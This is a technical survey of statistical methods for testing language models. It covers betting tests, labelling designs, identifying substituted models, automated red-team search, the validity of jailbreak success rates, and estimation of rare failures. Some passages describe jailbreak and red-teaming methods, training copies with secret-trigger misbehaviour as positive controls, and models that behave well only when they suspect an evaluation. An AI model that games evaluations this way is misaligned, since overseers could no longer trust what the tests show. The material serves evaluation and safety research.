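By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes fair or losing bets, and can never go below zero, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20. The evaluator can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20 times its starting value. Three failures and five passes multiply it by 4³ × 0.842⁵ = 27, which is enough to reject the claim. The evaluator can also keep testing if the early results are not enough to reject the claim, which an ordinary significance test would not allow.

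If the failure probability is 0.20, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by the KL divergence per response, here 0.14 nats, and reaching 20 takes about 21 responses. KL divergence is therefore also the right measure for choosing inputs for a simple betting test. A wrong alternative doesn't cause false positives, but it can leave the test with little power. If the true probability is 0.10, the claim is false, but bets based on 0.20 are too large, and the logarithm of the capital falls by 0.016 nats per response on average. With bets based on 0.10, the capital would grow, but reaching 20 would take about 145 responses. An evaluator who is unsure which alternative to use can divide the starting capital among several and add up the capital each one produces.

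### Choosing which responses to label

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, applied betting tests to a common decision. A developer has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed the same within a tolerance δ. For each prompt, the outcome y is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. Human labels reveal y but are expensive. A language model acting as a judge predicts an average outcome m(x) for every prompt x before anyone labels anything, and μ is the average of these predictions. Each labelled prompt then gives an estimate of the change in accuracy,

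Z = μ + (y − m(x)) / r(x),

where r(x) is how often the design selects the prompt relative to uniform sampling. To test the claim that accuracy has improved by no more than δ, the evaluator multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where λ is the size of the bet.

This factor must not be negative for any label that could occur, or Ville's inequality fails. Suppose the judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. The predicted outcome is 0.985, but the label could still be −1, which is nearly 2 lower. Neyman allocation, the best split for estimating an average, gives few tests to this prompt because its outcome hardly varies. It labels the prompt about a sixth as often as one where the judge gives each version a 40% chance of being the only correct one. If the design selects the first prompt a tenth as often as uniform sampling would, a label of −1 would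 lower Z by about 20. The bet could then be at most about 0.05, compared with 0.5 under uniform sampling. Every bet must stay that small even if no such label ever appears, so the evidence grows slowly.

Zhou and colleagues derived the design for which the capital grows fastest. It labels every prompt at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction, and puts the remaining tests where they speed up the growth most. They prove that, for very strict error levels, no other test based on these estimates needs fewer draws on average. When each label gives so little evidence that even the best bets are small, the optimal design approaches Neyman allocation. The two designs differ most when the judge is accurate and the change is well outside the tolerance.

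The table shows how many labels other designs needed, as a multiple of the number the optimal design needed. The simulations used pools of 3,000 prompts and judges of varying accuracy. The MMLU-Pro tests used real model updates, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and the answer key in place of human labels.

| Design | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, corrected with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
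| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Neyman allocation needed more labels when the judge was more accurate. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. The optimal design needed 518 labels with the more accurate judge.

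Uniform sampling with a correction from the judge achieves most of the reduction in labels. In the simulations it came within 16% of the optimal design, and it takes far less work to set up. The optimal design's efficiency also depends on how well calibrated the judge's probabilities are. When the simulated judge was severely overconfident, the design needed nearly twice as many labels as a version that recalibrated the probabilities as labels came in. The guarantee against wrong decisions holds with or without recalibration.

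### Identifying a model

A company that pays for one model through an online interface may suspect that it is receiving a different one. Each candidate model is then a hypothesis, and the evaluator needs prompts that the candidates answer differently.

Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, divide the task into two stages because writing good prompts or building task environments costs money before any testing begins. In the first stage, the evaluator samples responses from all the known candidate models and records which pairs each prompt separates by a required margin. The evaluator then looks for the cheapest collection of prompts that separates every pair, which is a weighted set cover problem. In the second stage, the evaluator gives prompts from this collection to the unknown model one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier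 responses.

Das and Gupta also give an upper limit on the number of tests in the second stage. With M candidates, an allowed error probability ε and a margin η (the sum of the absolute differences between two models' response probabilities), the best procedure needs on average no more than

(M − 1) · (8/η²) · ln((M − 1)/ε)

tests, apart from rounding. For 94 candidates, a margin of 0.5 and a 5% error, that is about 22,400. The limit comes from a knockout tournament in which the current winner meets each remaining candidate in a separate series of tests, so it ignores the fact that one response can count against many candidates at once. The paper contains no experiments.

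*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) shows how few tests can be enough in practice. Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to up to 96 questions, such as "Name a sound", and repeated each question eight times. The counts of each model's answers form its profile. To identify a model, he adds up the log probabilities of its new answers under each profile and picks the profile with the highest total. This is the likelihood comparison from the start of this section, applied to 94 hypotheses. One answer to each of 40 questions identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. An open-ended answer can carry much more than one bit of information, which helps explain why so few are needed.

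Parikh also tested whether the choice of questions matters. He built a set by repeatedly adding the question that most raised the probability given to the true model. He used half of the answers to choose questions and the other half to score them. The results below are for two answers per question.

| Questions | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 87.9% |
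| 25 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

Ten selected questions did slightly better than fifteen random ones, which reached 80.6%. The selection was unstable, and the first ten questions selected from each half of the data had only four in common. Many questions probably carry similar information, so several sets work about equally well. Parikh expects the advantage to be smaller on models that weren't used to select the questions.

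An evaluator may care about a property of a model more than its name, for example whether its training data included sensitive documents. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, noted that the choice of prompts affects how well such a property shows up, and that nobody can tell which prompts are better without some prior understanding of the models. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, try to learn this from a collection of models for which the property is already known. They express the squared distance between two models' responses to a prompt q as

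Σ αₖ(q) · φₖ(f, f′),

where f and f′ are the models, φₖ is how much they differ in direction k, and αₖ(q) is how strongly the prompt brings out that direction. They call this the *discriminative factorization*. A prompt whose weights αₖ are all zero cannot help.

If a random prompt has no weight in a given direction with probability ρ, then m random prompts all miss that direction with probability ρᵐ. With r directions, the chance that the prompts are useless for classification is at most about rρᵐ, plus a term that shrinks with more known models but not with more prompts. For one direction and ρ = 0.7, eleven prompts bring ρᵐ below 2.5%.

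Helm and colleagues tried the method on three auditing tasks: detecting models fine-tuned on political questions, models with a hidden instruction to recommend natural remedies and traditional approaches, and models with access to restricted company documents. On all three, errors were lowest with prompts the method rated as informative, higher with random prompts, and highest with prompts it rated as uninformative. On the document task, about ten informative prompts brought the error close to zero. But the ratings only loosely matched the researchers' own sets of relevant and irrelevant prompts, with agreement of 0.15 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompts written to be irrelevant still allowed better-than-chance classification, so few real prompts have a weight of exactly zero.

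### When the truth is not on the list

All these designs concentrate tests on inputs where the listed hypotheses disagree, which is a weakness if none of them is true. In the example with a leak fault and a citation fault, suppose the update actually made the model give wrong medical doses. The model would still respond to inputs A and C as a sound model would. After about 90 tests, the evidence would favor "sound" over each listed fault by a hundred to one, but an evaluator would be badly mistaken to take this as proof that the update is safe.

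A hypothesis that is nearly right can also mislead. Suppose the model fails on A with probability 0.05, but the listed hypotheses are 0.01 and 0.10 ("faulty"). We would expect about ten failures in 200 responses, and exactly ten would give a likelihood ratio of 137 in favor of "faulty". But a model that failed with probability 0.10 should fail about 20 times, and would have only about a 1% chance of failing ten times or fewer. The likelihood ratio only compares the two hypotheses with each other, so it can strongly favor one even when both fit the data badly.

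Parikh audited a commercial service that routes requests to many providers, using a method that always names one of 94 listed models, even if the true one is missing. Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4, with Maverick ranked 91st, and later checks confirmed the substitution. Another, advertised as DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched a Qwen model, but the match changed between runs, and Parikh warns against concluding that the endpoint actually served that model. An endpoint could also be running a known model with a hidden system prompt, a combination not on the list. In a separate test, adding a system prompt lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

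One reply is to state the hypothesis under test broadly. The claim "at most 0.05" covers every lower failure probability, so the betting test protects against false positives even without a complete list of alternatives. Parikh similarly compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, which requires no list of possible substitutes. However, a broad test can detect a difference without identifying what differs. Parikh's comparison flagged 22 endpoints, including all four mismatches. The other 18 still matched the claimed model, and some of the differences probably came from settings such as whether the model reasons before answering.

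The evaluator can also check whether the leading hypothesis predicts the observed number of failures, and add new hypotheses if it doesn't. Yuh and colleagues automate this step by giving the language model the errors of the current equations and asking it for new equations. In one run, the true equation was missing at first and was added after nine observations. This check only works if the tests include inputs on which the leading hypothesis is wrong, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for inputs that the design would not choose. Spreading a tenth of the tests over ordinary use would soon reveal a common problem with medical doses, but would probably miss one that appears only when a user mentions a particular drug.

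## Searching for a failure when the triggering input is unknown

An evaluator who has a list of possible faults can choose inputs that tell them apart, but often there is no list. For example, a developer may worry that a chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine. A pharmacist would recognize a dangerous dose at once, but nobody knows which questions produce one.

If a share q of the candidate inputs cause a failure, random testing takes 1/q tests on average to find one. Search methods aim to need fewer tests by choosing inputs based on earlier results and guesses about where the model is weak. A person or a second language model usually writes these inputs during the search.

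### One failure, many failures, or the pattern behind them

A search can stop at the first failure if the evaluator only has to show that a safeguard can break. A developer who plans to retrain the model needs many different failures, because a repair based on one example may fix only that example. Someone who wants to predict where the model will fail next needs to identify the failure mode, the recurring pattern behind individual failures.

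A plain count of failures serves the last two goals badly. Say one search produces 50 failures that are all rewordings of the same question, and another produces 12 failures, three from each of four failure modes. The first wins on the count, though a developer would learn more from the second. *ProbeLLM* proposes a score that limits the credit for each mode:

U = Σ min(nₖ, m),

where nₖ is the number of failures found in mode k and m is the cap. With a cap of 5, the first search scores 5 and the second scores 12. A few failures per mode still earn credit, since a single case is weak evidence of a pattern.

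### Following up a weakness or looking elsewhere

Two standard rules for dividing tests between known weak areas and barely searched ones come from the multi-armed bandit problem, which models gambling on slot machines with unknown odds.

The first gives each area a score made up of its observed failure share and a bonus for having had few tests:

score = failures/n + β · √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of tests in that area, N is the total number of tests, and β sets how much the evaluator values exploring. Take one area with six failures in ten tests and another with none in two. With β = 1, the scores are 1.10 and 1.11, so the next test goes to the area that has never failed. If that test passes too, the score there drops to 0.92 and the search returns to the known weakness. With β = ½, the search would have stayed with the known weakness all along.

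The other rule, *Thompson sampling*, resembles Morikawa and colleagues' rule for splitting tests between classes, but it draws a plausible failure probability for each area and tests the area with the highest draw. In the same example, the area with two clean tests would get the next test about 10% of the time. An untested area would get it 42% of the time if the known weakness were the only alternative. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to choose among 12 categories of risk, such as prompt injection or an agent acquiring more permissions than it needs.

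Both rules reward failures, whether or not they are new. Once a search has found one prompt that causes a failure, it can keep rewording that prompt, and the share of failures in that area climbs towards 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose where to test separately from how to test. The model that writes the tests receives short descriptions of earlier ones and has to vary something, such as the language, the format or the role of the supposed user. It also records what it changed, so a reviewer can check whether the new test really differs.

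Until a test fails, neither rule has anything to follow up, so the search can only spread out over the possible inputs. Following up a failure helps only if similar inputs also tend to fail. That is a reasonable assumption for a gap in a model's knowledge of chemistry, but not for a model that misbehaves only when the input contains one exact password.

### ProbeLLM, step by step

*ProbeLLM* restricts itself to questions with checkable answers, which makes failures easy to recognize. The search then works as follows:

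1. It takes questions from an existing benchmark and runs them until it has collected some that the tested model gets wrong. These are the starting points.
2. It chooses between two modes, using the score with the bonus for few tests. "Macro" looks for new topics, and "Micro" varies a question already asked.
3. Each mode has its own tree of earlier questions, in which every question hangs from the one that inspired it. The same score guides the search down the tree to a question that has room for another offshoot.
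4. A generator model writes the new question. In Macro mode, it sees representative questions from the topics covered so far and has to write about something else. In Micro mode, it changes names or details. It can run Python code and search the web to establish the correct answer.
5. The tested model answers, and a judge model compares the answer with the reference. The result updates the failure counts of every question on the path through the tree.
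6. When the budget runs out, a language model describes the error in each failure. The system groups failures by question and error together, because grouping by question alone would mostly sort them by topic. Failures that resemble no others remain ungrouped.
7. For each large group, a language model receives a few typical failures and a few from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. From these it writes a description of the failure mode. The pairs are there to show where the failure stops, so that the description doesn't claim too much.

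In the main experiment, each of 12 models answered 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failed 71% to 90% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed 35% to 47%. For four models, the paper also compares the groups of failures found by the search with the groups of failures on the original benchmarks.

| Tested model | Groups from benchmarks (average size) | Groups from search (average size) |
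|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

The search did not find more groups simply by collecting more failures. For Llama, the groups contain about 240 failures in both columns. However, Micro mode writes families of closely related questions, and a method that looks for dense groups will tend to find one in each family, so some of the extra groups may be near-duplicates. The groups also depend on the grouping method's settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one of 25 combinations of settings did so under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the model.

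The search does not use the capped score U, which the paper calls difficult to optimize directly. The rule in steps 2 and 3 uses the plain failure share instead, so it does not lower the value of a sixth failure of the same kind. Any encouragement of variety comes from the bonus for few tests and the instructions in Macro mode.

The two baselines were AutoDetect, which uses low-scoring questions to identify suspected weak topics and writes harder questions on them, and PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the model's responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, 71% to 90% of *ProbeLLM*'s questions produced errors, compared with 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's and 35% to 46% of PAIR's. *ProbeLLM* also left fewer failures ungrouped, 37% compared with 61% and 77% for the baselines. But the methods didn't have equal budgets, and *ProbeLLM* started from questions the model had already failed, while the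 baselines started from a sample of the benchmarks. The paper seems right to offer the comparison only as a reference point.

Human reviewers checked the generated material and found about 94% of the reference answers correct. A wrong reference answer usually makes a good response look like a failure, and these false failures make up a larger share of the total for better models. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, failed 29% of its questions on average. If 6% of its questions had wrong reference answers, about a fifth of its apparent failures could be false.

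### Training a model to write the prompts

A pass/fail result contains no hint that a test came close. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, used a graded signal, the probability that the tested model assigns to an unwanted response. This probability can rise from one attempt to the next long before the model actually gives the response. (The evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.)

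One study trained an *investigator*, a language model that receives an unwanted behaviour and writes a prompt meant to cause it. The investigator first learned from ordinary conversations to guess the prompt from the response. It then wrote several prompts for each target, and the training favoured those that made the unwanted response more probable. For behaviours defined by a description instead of an exact text, one model first wrote a response that would fit the description, and another wrote a prompt to produce that response.

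The second stage made the prompts more effective but much less varied. In a test on web text, the investigator learned mostly to ask the model to repeat the wanted words. The entropy of its prompts, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.90 to 0.40. The researchers then trained more investigators, with a penalty on any prompt that earlier ones were likely to write. These found other strategies, such as opening with a list of topics that leads naturally to the wanted text. A mixture of four investigators had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts also worked better than those of the single investigator.

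The hallucination targets were 3,600 false claims from TruthfulQA, and the aberrant behaviour targets were 3,804 descriptions from a manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The tested model was Llama 3.1 8B, and each success rate is for the best of 25 prompts.

| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| First and second stage | 83.7% | 80.6% |
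| Mixture with the variety penalty | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the success came in the first stage. Allowing 25 attempts also means that a low success rate per attempt can produce a high overall rate. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 84% of the time. Pooling the prompts of three investigators raised the hallucination figure to 93%, but this used 75 attempts per claim. The paper gives no result for 75 attempts by one investigator, so the gain could have come from the variety of prompts or just from the extra attempts.

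The success rates also depend on a weak judge, because the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and graded them. In one printed example, the prompt is written in the voice of someone turning into a vampire, and the model continues the story. The paper counts this as support for the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, though most people would call it playing along with fiction.

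### Adaptive and uniform search on equal budgets

Comparisons that favor adaptive search often change several things at once. Zhang and colleagues report that their adaptive system found a higher share of failures than replaying stored prompts did, for every model with a baseline. But the adaptive system also rewrote the prompts, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning from earlier failures and how much came from rewriting.

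Li (2026), in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, isolated the first of these. A program generated the tests from 12 to 18 short reasoning tasks. It could vary the requested answer format, add an irrelevant number or a tempting shortcut, and add an instruction about reading order. The adaptive sampler favored options that had appeared in earlier failures, while the uniform sampler chose all options equally often. Both had the same tasks, models and number of tests.

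A wrong answer counted as a failure only if it passed an audit. The altered prompt had to preserve the original task, the program had to have read the model's final answer correctly, and that answer had to really differ from the correct one. Of 65 apparent failures, 61 passed. The other four were formatting or answer-extraction errors, such as a yes/no answer that the program misread.

| Comparison | Responses in total | Confirmed failures: adaptive / uniform | Distinct failing prompts: adaptive / uniform |
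|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 12 tasks | 270 | 15 / 17 | 10 / 12 |
| One model, 18 tasks | 90 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Same model, no initial preferences | 192 | 13 / 11 | 12 / 11 |

The adaptive sampler had no advantage: it found 30 confirmed failures, and the uniform sampler found 31. Most of the failing prompts turned up in both searches. Counting distinct prompts also mattered, because the 24 confirmed failures in the last comparison came from only 12 prompts.

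These conditions left little room for adaptation to help. About one test in nine produced a confirmed failure, so even a random search would find its first one quickly. The adaptive rule also responded weakly to failures. In the last comparison, where all options started equal, a single failure raised an option's chance of selection from 33% to at most 38%. The result is little evidence about rules that respond more strongly, or about failures that occur once in 10,000 tests. It does show why a new search method should have to beat uniform sampling with the same resources, counting only audited, distinct failures.

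### What an attack success rate measures

A confirmed failure proves that the model can fail. Confirmation includes running the input again for fresh responses, because a search also picks out inputs that failed by chance. The share of attempts that find a failure is harder to interpret, because it depends on the searcher as much as on the model. *ProbeLLM*, for example, repeated the search with different models writing the questions. The table gives the average share of failed questions over the same four benchmarks.

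| Model writing the questions | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 56% |

Gemini looks safer than DeepSeek in the first row, slightly less safe in the second and equally safe in the third. The tested models did not change between rows. Llama's higher numbers may also include more faulty questions.

The same problem affects the *attack success rate*, which researchers usually report for jailbreaks (prompts or settings designed to make a model comply with a harmful request). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing these rates. The estimands, or quantities the rates are meant to estimate, must be comparable, which the paper calls *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must validly measure its estimand.

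Their main example of the first condition is a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first attack sampled 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The second sampled a single response. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of attempts.

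Researchers tested how far repetition alone can go by sending 160 requests from another study, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but if a jailbreak method can't beat plain repetition, its success rate isn't evidence that its technique helps.

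A valid measurement needs requests that are really harmful. Of ten requests that the other study had filed under forbidden political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering the harmless ones raises a model's attack success rate even though it isn't unsafe to answer them.

The judge can also create a difference between models where none exists. If the true success rate is α, the expected observed rate is

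(share of real successes that the judge catches) · α + (share of non-successes it wrongly flags) · (1 − α).

Suppose α is 0.5 for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failed attempts. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The observed success rates are 46% and 60%, although the models are equally vulnerable. The evaluator can't detect this problem from overall accuracy, and so has to check the judge's two kinds of error separately for each model and each attack. Such differences do occur. One group of researchers noticed that Claude 2.1 had a particular way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for a harmful response.

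None of these objections applies when researchers claim only that their search found an example of a failure, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt such work. Estimating the probability of failure in use from search results is a separate problem.

### How much a silent search should change anyone's mind

When a search finds nothing, either the model is safe or the search was too weak. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this as a comparison of two hypotheses. Let q₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure if the model has an unacceptable risk, and q₀ the probability that it finds one if the risk is acceptable. After n independent searches that all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

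((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one silent search divides the odds of an unacceptable risk by nine. An evaluator who started at 50% should now be at 10%. But if q₀ is 0.85, because the search breaks nearly every model it meets, the odds fall only by a factor of 1.5 and the evaluator should still be at 40%. The attack success rate against unsafe models is the same 0.9 in both cases. (These values are illustrations and don't describe any real search.)

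How much a positive result changes the odds also depends on the question. With the second set of values, finding a failure multiplies the odds of an unacceptable risk by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. If the question is whether the model can produce the failure at all, q₀ is the chance of a false alarm. If the audit wrongly confirms a failure 1% of the time, a confirmed failure can multiply the odds that the model can produce it by up to 100.

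If the hypotheses are about the failure rate, even a failure can be reassuring. Kaur gives an example with 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests. If the failure rate on such prompts is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no failures in 520 tests favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Finding one failure still favors the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because we would expect about five failures at the higher rate. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, finding no failures favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and finding one favors the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

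Finding no failure in a targeted search can be much stronger evidence that a model is safe than finding none with a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model (q₁ = 0.9) and a 10% chance in an acceptable one (q₀ = 0.1). If the two models fail on 0.1% and 0.05% of prompts, an evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match the evidence from one search that finds nothing. How much evidence the evaluator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 1/100, which takes three such searches.

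The n in the formula counts whole searches. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one search, because a wrong idea at the start can misdirect all hundred. A second search counts as independent only if it starts from scratch, with another person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur expects that counting prompts instead of searches will be the most common way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favor.

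### Planting a failure to measure the search

If a search finds nothing, the evaluator can't tell how much that means without knowing q₁, the chance that a search finds a failure when one exists. The evaluator can't learn q₁ from a model whose failures are unknown. A direct way to measure it is to train a copy of the model to misbehave on a secret kind of input, then give the copy to searchers who don't know the trigger. The share of independent searches that find the failure estimates q₁. Kaur calls a reference model known to be capable of the failure a *positive control*, and writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

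The estimate needs a margin of error. If nine of ten searches find the planted failure, the estimate is 0.9, but the 95% lower bound is only 0.61. With q₀ at 0.1, a search of the real model that finds nothing divides the odds by 2.3 using the lower bound, rather than by nine using the estimate. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model whose risk is known to be acceptable, but an upper bound on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation.

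More fundamentally, natural failures may not resemble planted ones. People choose the planted trigger, so other people, or language models trained on human writing, may guess it more easily than a trigger that arose by accident in training. The training that plants the failure may also affect nearby inputs, and an adaptive search could use those effects to find the trigger. But a planted failure with one exact trigger may be harder to find than a natural weakness that shows up across a whole topic.

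A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If the planted copy misbehaves whenever it sees its trigger, but the real model behaves well whenever it suspects an evaluation, the measured q₁ is too high for the real model. Kaur considers this the most serious form of the problem because the formula will then overstate how strongly finding no failure suggests that none exists.

Planting several kinds of failure helps, provided the evaluator reports the results for each kind separately. Suppose a search finds 90% of planted failures that depend on the topic of a question, but only 10% of those that appear late in a long conversation. The average power is 50%, so with q₀ at 0.1, a search that finds nothing would seem to divide the odds of a failure by 1.8. But if the real model's failure is the kind that appears late in a conversation, q₁ and q₀ are both 0.1, and finding nothing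 provides no evidence about whether the failure exists.

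## Failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

When a search finds no failures, the result is hard to interpret because we don't know how likely the search was to find one. Random tests avoid this problem because their chance of hitting a failure depends only on the failure rate. Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 inputs independently from the usage distribution, takes one response to each, and sees no failures. If the failure rate were 0.001, all 3,000 tests would pass with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Higher rates would make this result less likely, so 0.001 is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n.

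The 95% means that an evaluator who reports 3/n after every clean run will give a bound below the true rate in at most about one evaluation in twenty. The bound also assumes a judge who never misses a failure. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.002.

A failure rate of 0.001 would still produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

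Estimating the rate of failures this rare requires searching for them. Random draws will almost always produce zero failures whether the rate is one in ten million or one in ten billion, so the evaluator needs tests that come closer to the failures. Examples of failures don't show how often failures occur, so the evaluator also needs a rule for converting the results into a rate. *Importance sampling* does this with weights, and assumes the search reaches every important group of failing inputs. *Splitting* divides the path to a failure into stages, and assumes some graded score rises along the way. *Extrapolation* extends a trend among the worst inputs in a sample, and assumes the trend continues in a much larger deployment.

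### Sampling towards the failures

Importance weights can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when failures are rare. Suppose one kind of input always fails and makes up a millionth of use. If the evaluator knows this and draws 100 inputs, each with a one-half probability of being that kind, each failure has a weight of two millionths. The estimate then has a standard error of 10% of the true rate. Drawing inputs at random from use would take about 100 million tests to reach the same precision.

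It is hard to find a good selection rule without knowing which inputs fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced this problem for language models as *low-probability estimation*. To be able to check the answers, they used small transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with one, two or four layers. They specified eight input distributions exactly, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used cases where the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

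Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get reference probabilities. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities using 2¹⁶ model runs, or 65,536, which is too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target. One treated each position in the input separately and favored tokens that, on average, raised the model's score for the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that work only in combination. It proposed replacements using a rule from a program for writing jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that an evaluator can turn any red-teaming method into an estimate in this way if they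 can calculate the weights.

Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, can estimate the failure rate without finding a failing input. Activations are the numbers that a model computes between input and output. The best version recorded the final activations for random inputs, split each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns n inputs into n² artificial sets of activations, which is over four billion with the full budget. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the target. However, the calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be independent.

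On average, both input searches were more accurate than activation extrapolation, which was more accurate than the constant guess that stood in for random sampling. The position-by-position search did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

They remain interested in activations because search can be hopeless in principle. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. No feasible search will find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the output as random immediately gives that code's probability.

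The same weighting works when the input is fixed and the response is random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made an unsafe version of each tested model by adding a fixed vector to its activations to make refusals less likely. They sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could mix the two models or use the unsafe one only for the opening of a response.

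Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. For each request, 1,000 weighted responses generally gave the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. This comparison can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, and it excluded requests for which the ordinary sample contained no harmful response. Their estimates as low as 5 in a trillion should therefore be treated with caution.

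Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one in a million probability of responding harmfully. The worst of 25 rewordings, none written as an attack, raised it to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for the same question worded differently.

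### Splitting a rare failure into stages

A rare failure can be the end of a chain of events that are each fairly common. Let s be a score for how close an input comes to causing a failure, with rising thresholds L₁ to Lₖ, the last of which counts as the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ Lₖ given s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

For example, the score could be the probability that the model assigns to a forbidden answer. The evaluator runs 1,000 random inputs and sets the first threshold at the score that the top 100 reach. The evaluator discards the other 900, copies the top 100 until there are 1,000 again, and makes small changes to the copies. A change is kept only if the score stays above the threshold and the change passes a further acceptance rule, which keeps the collection representative of the inputs that score this high in actual use. The evaluator then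 sets the second threshold at the score that the top 100 in the new collection reach, and repeats the process.

If the sixth threshold is the failure, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes at least 6,000 tests, and more if each copy goes through several changes. Random sampling would take a million tests, on average, to produce one failure. In the ideal case, where the inputs at each stage are independent, the standard error is about 23% of the rate. Random sampling would need over 18 million tests to match that.

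Small changes are hard to make in text, because replacing one word can change the score abruptly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore applied splitting to the model's final activations, which can change by any amount. They used the models, input distributions and range of target probabilities from Wu and Hilton's experiments. The method first fits a probability distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution to the activations that random inputs produce. It scores each set of activations by how far the target token is ahead of the highest-ranked other token, so the score is negative until the target ranks first. At each stage it discards the low-scoring sets, copies the others and moves the copies in small random steps biased towards typical activations.

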